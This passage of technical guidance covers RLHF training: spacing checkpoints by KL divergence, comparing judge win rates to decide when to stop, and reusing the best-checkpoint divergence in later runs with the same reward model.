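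During training, a sensible plan is to save checkpoints at equal steps in the square root of the KL divergence, such as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats, and have the judge compare each with the starting policy on the same held-out prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 1-point drop between checkpoints could easily be noise. If the win rate has clearly fallen, or has failed to improve at two checkpoints in a row while the score kept rising, it is time to stop training and return to the best checkpoint.

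When two checkpoints are too similar in quality to rank, the one with the lower divergence is the safer choice, because training too long does more harm than stopping too early. The best of many checkpoints tends to look better than it is, partly because of luck, so the final choice needs another comparison on new prompts, preferably with human judges.

The divergence at the best checkpoint is a useful guide for later runs with the same algorithm and reward model, even if the policy is larger, since Gao and colleagues found almost the same peak for two policy sizes. The search has to be repeated when the reward model changes.
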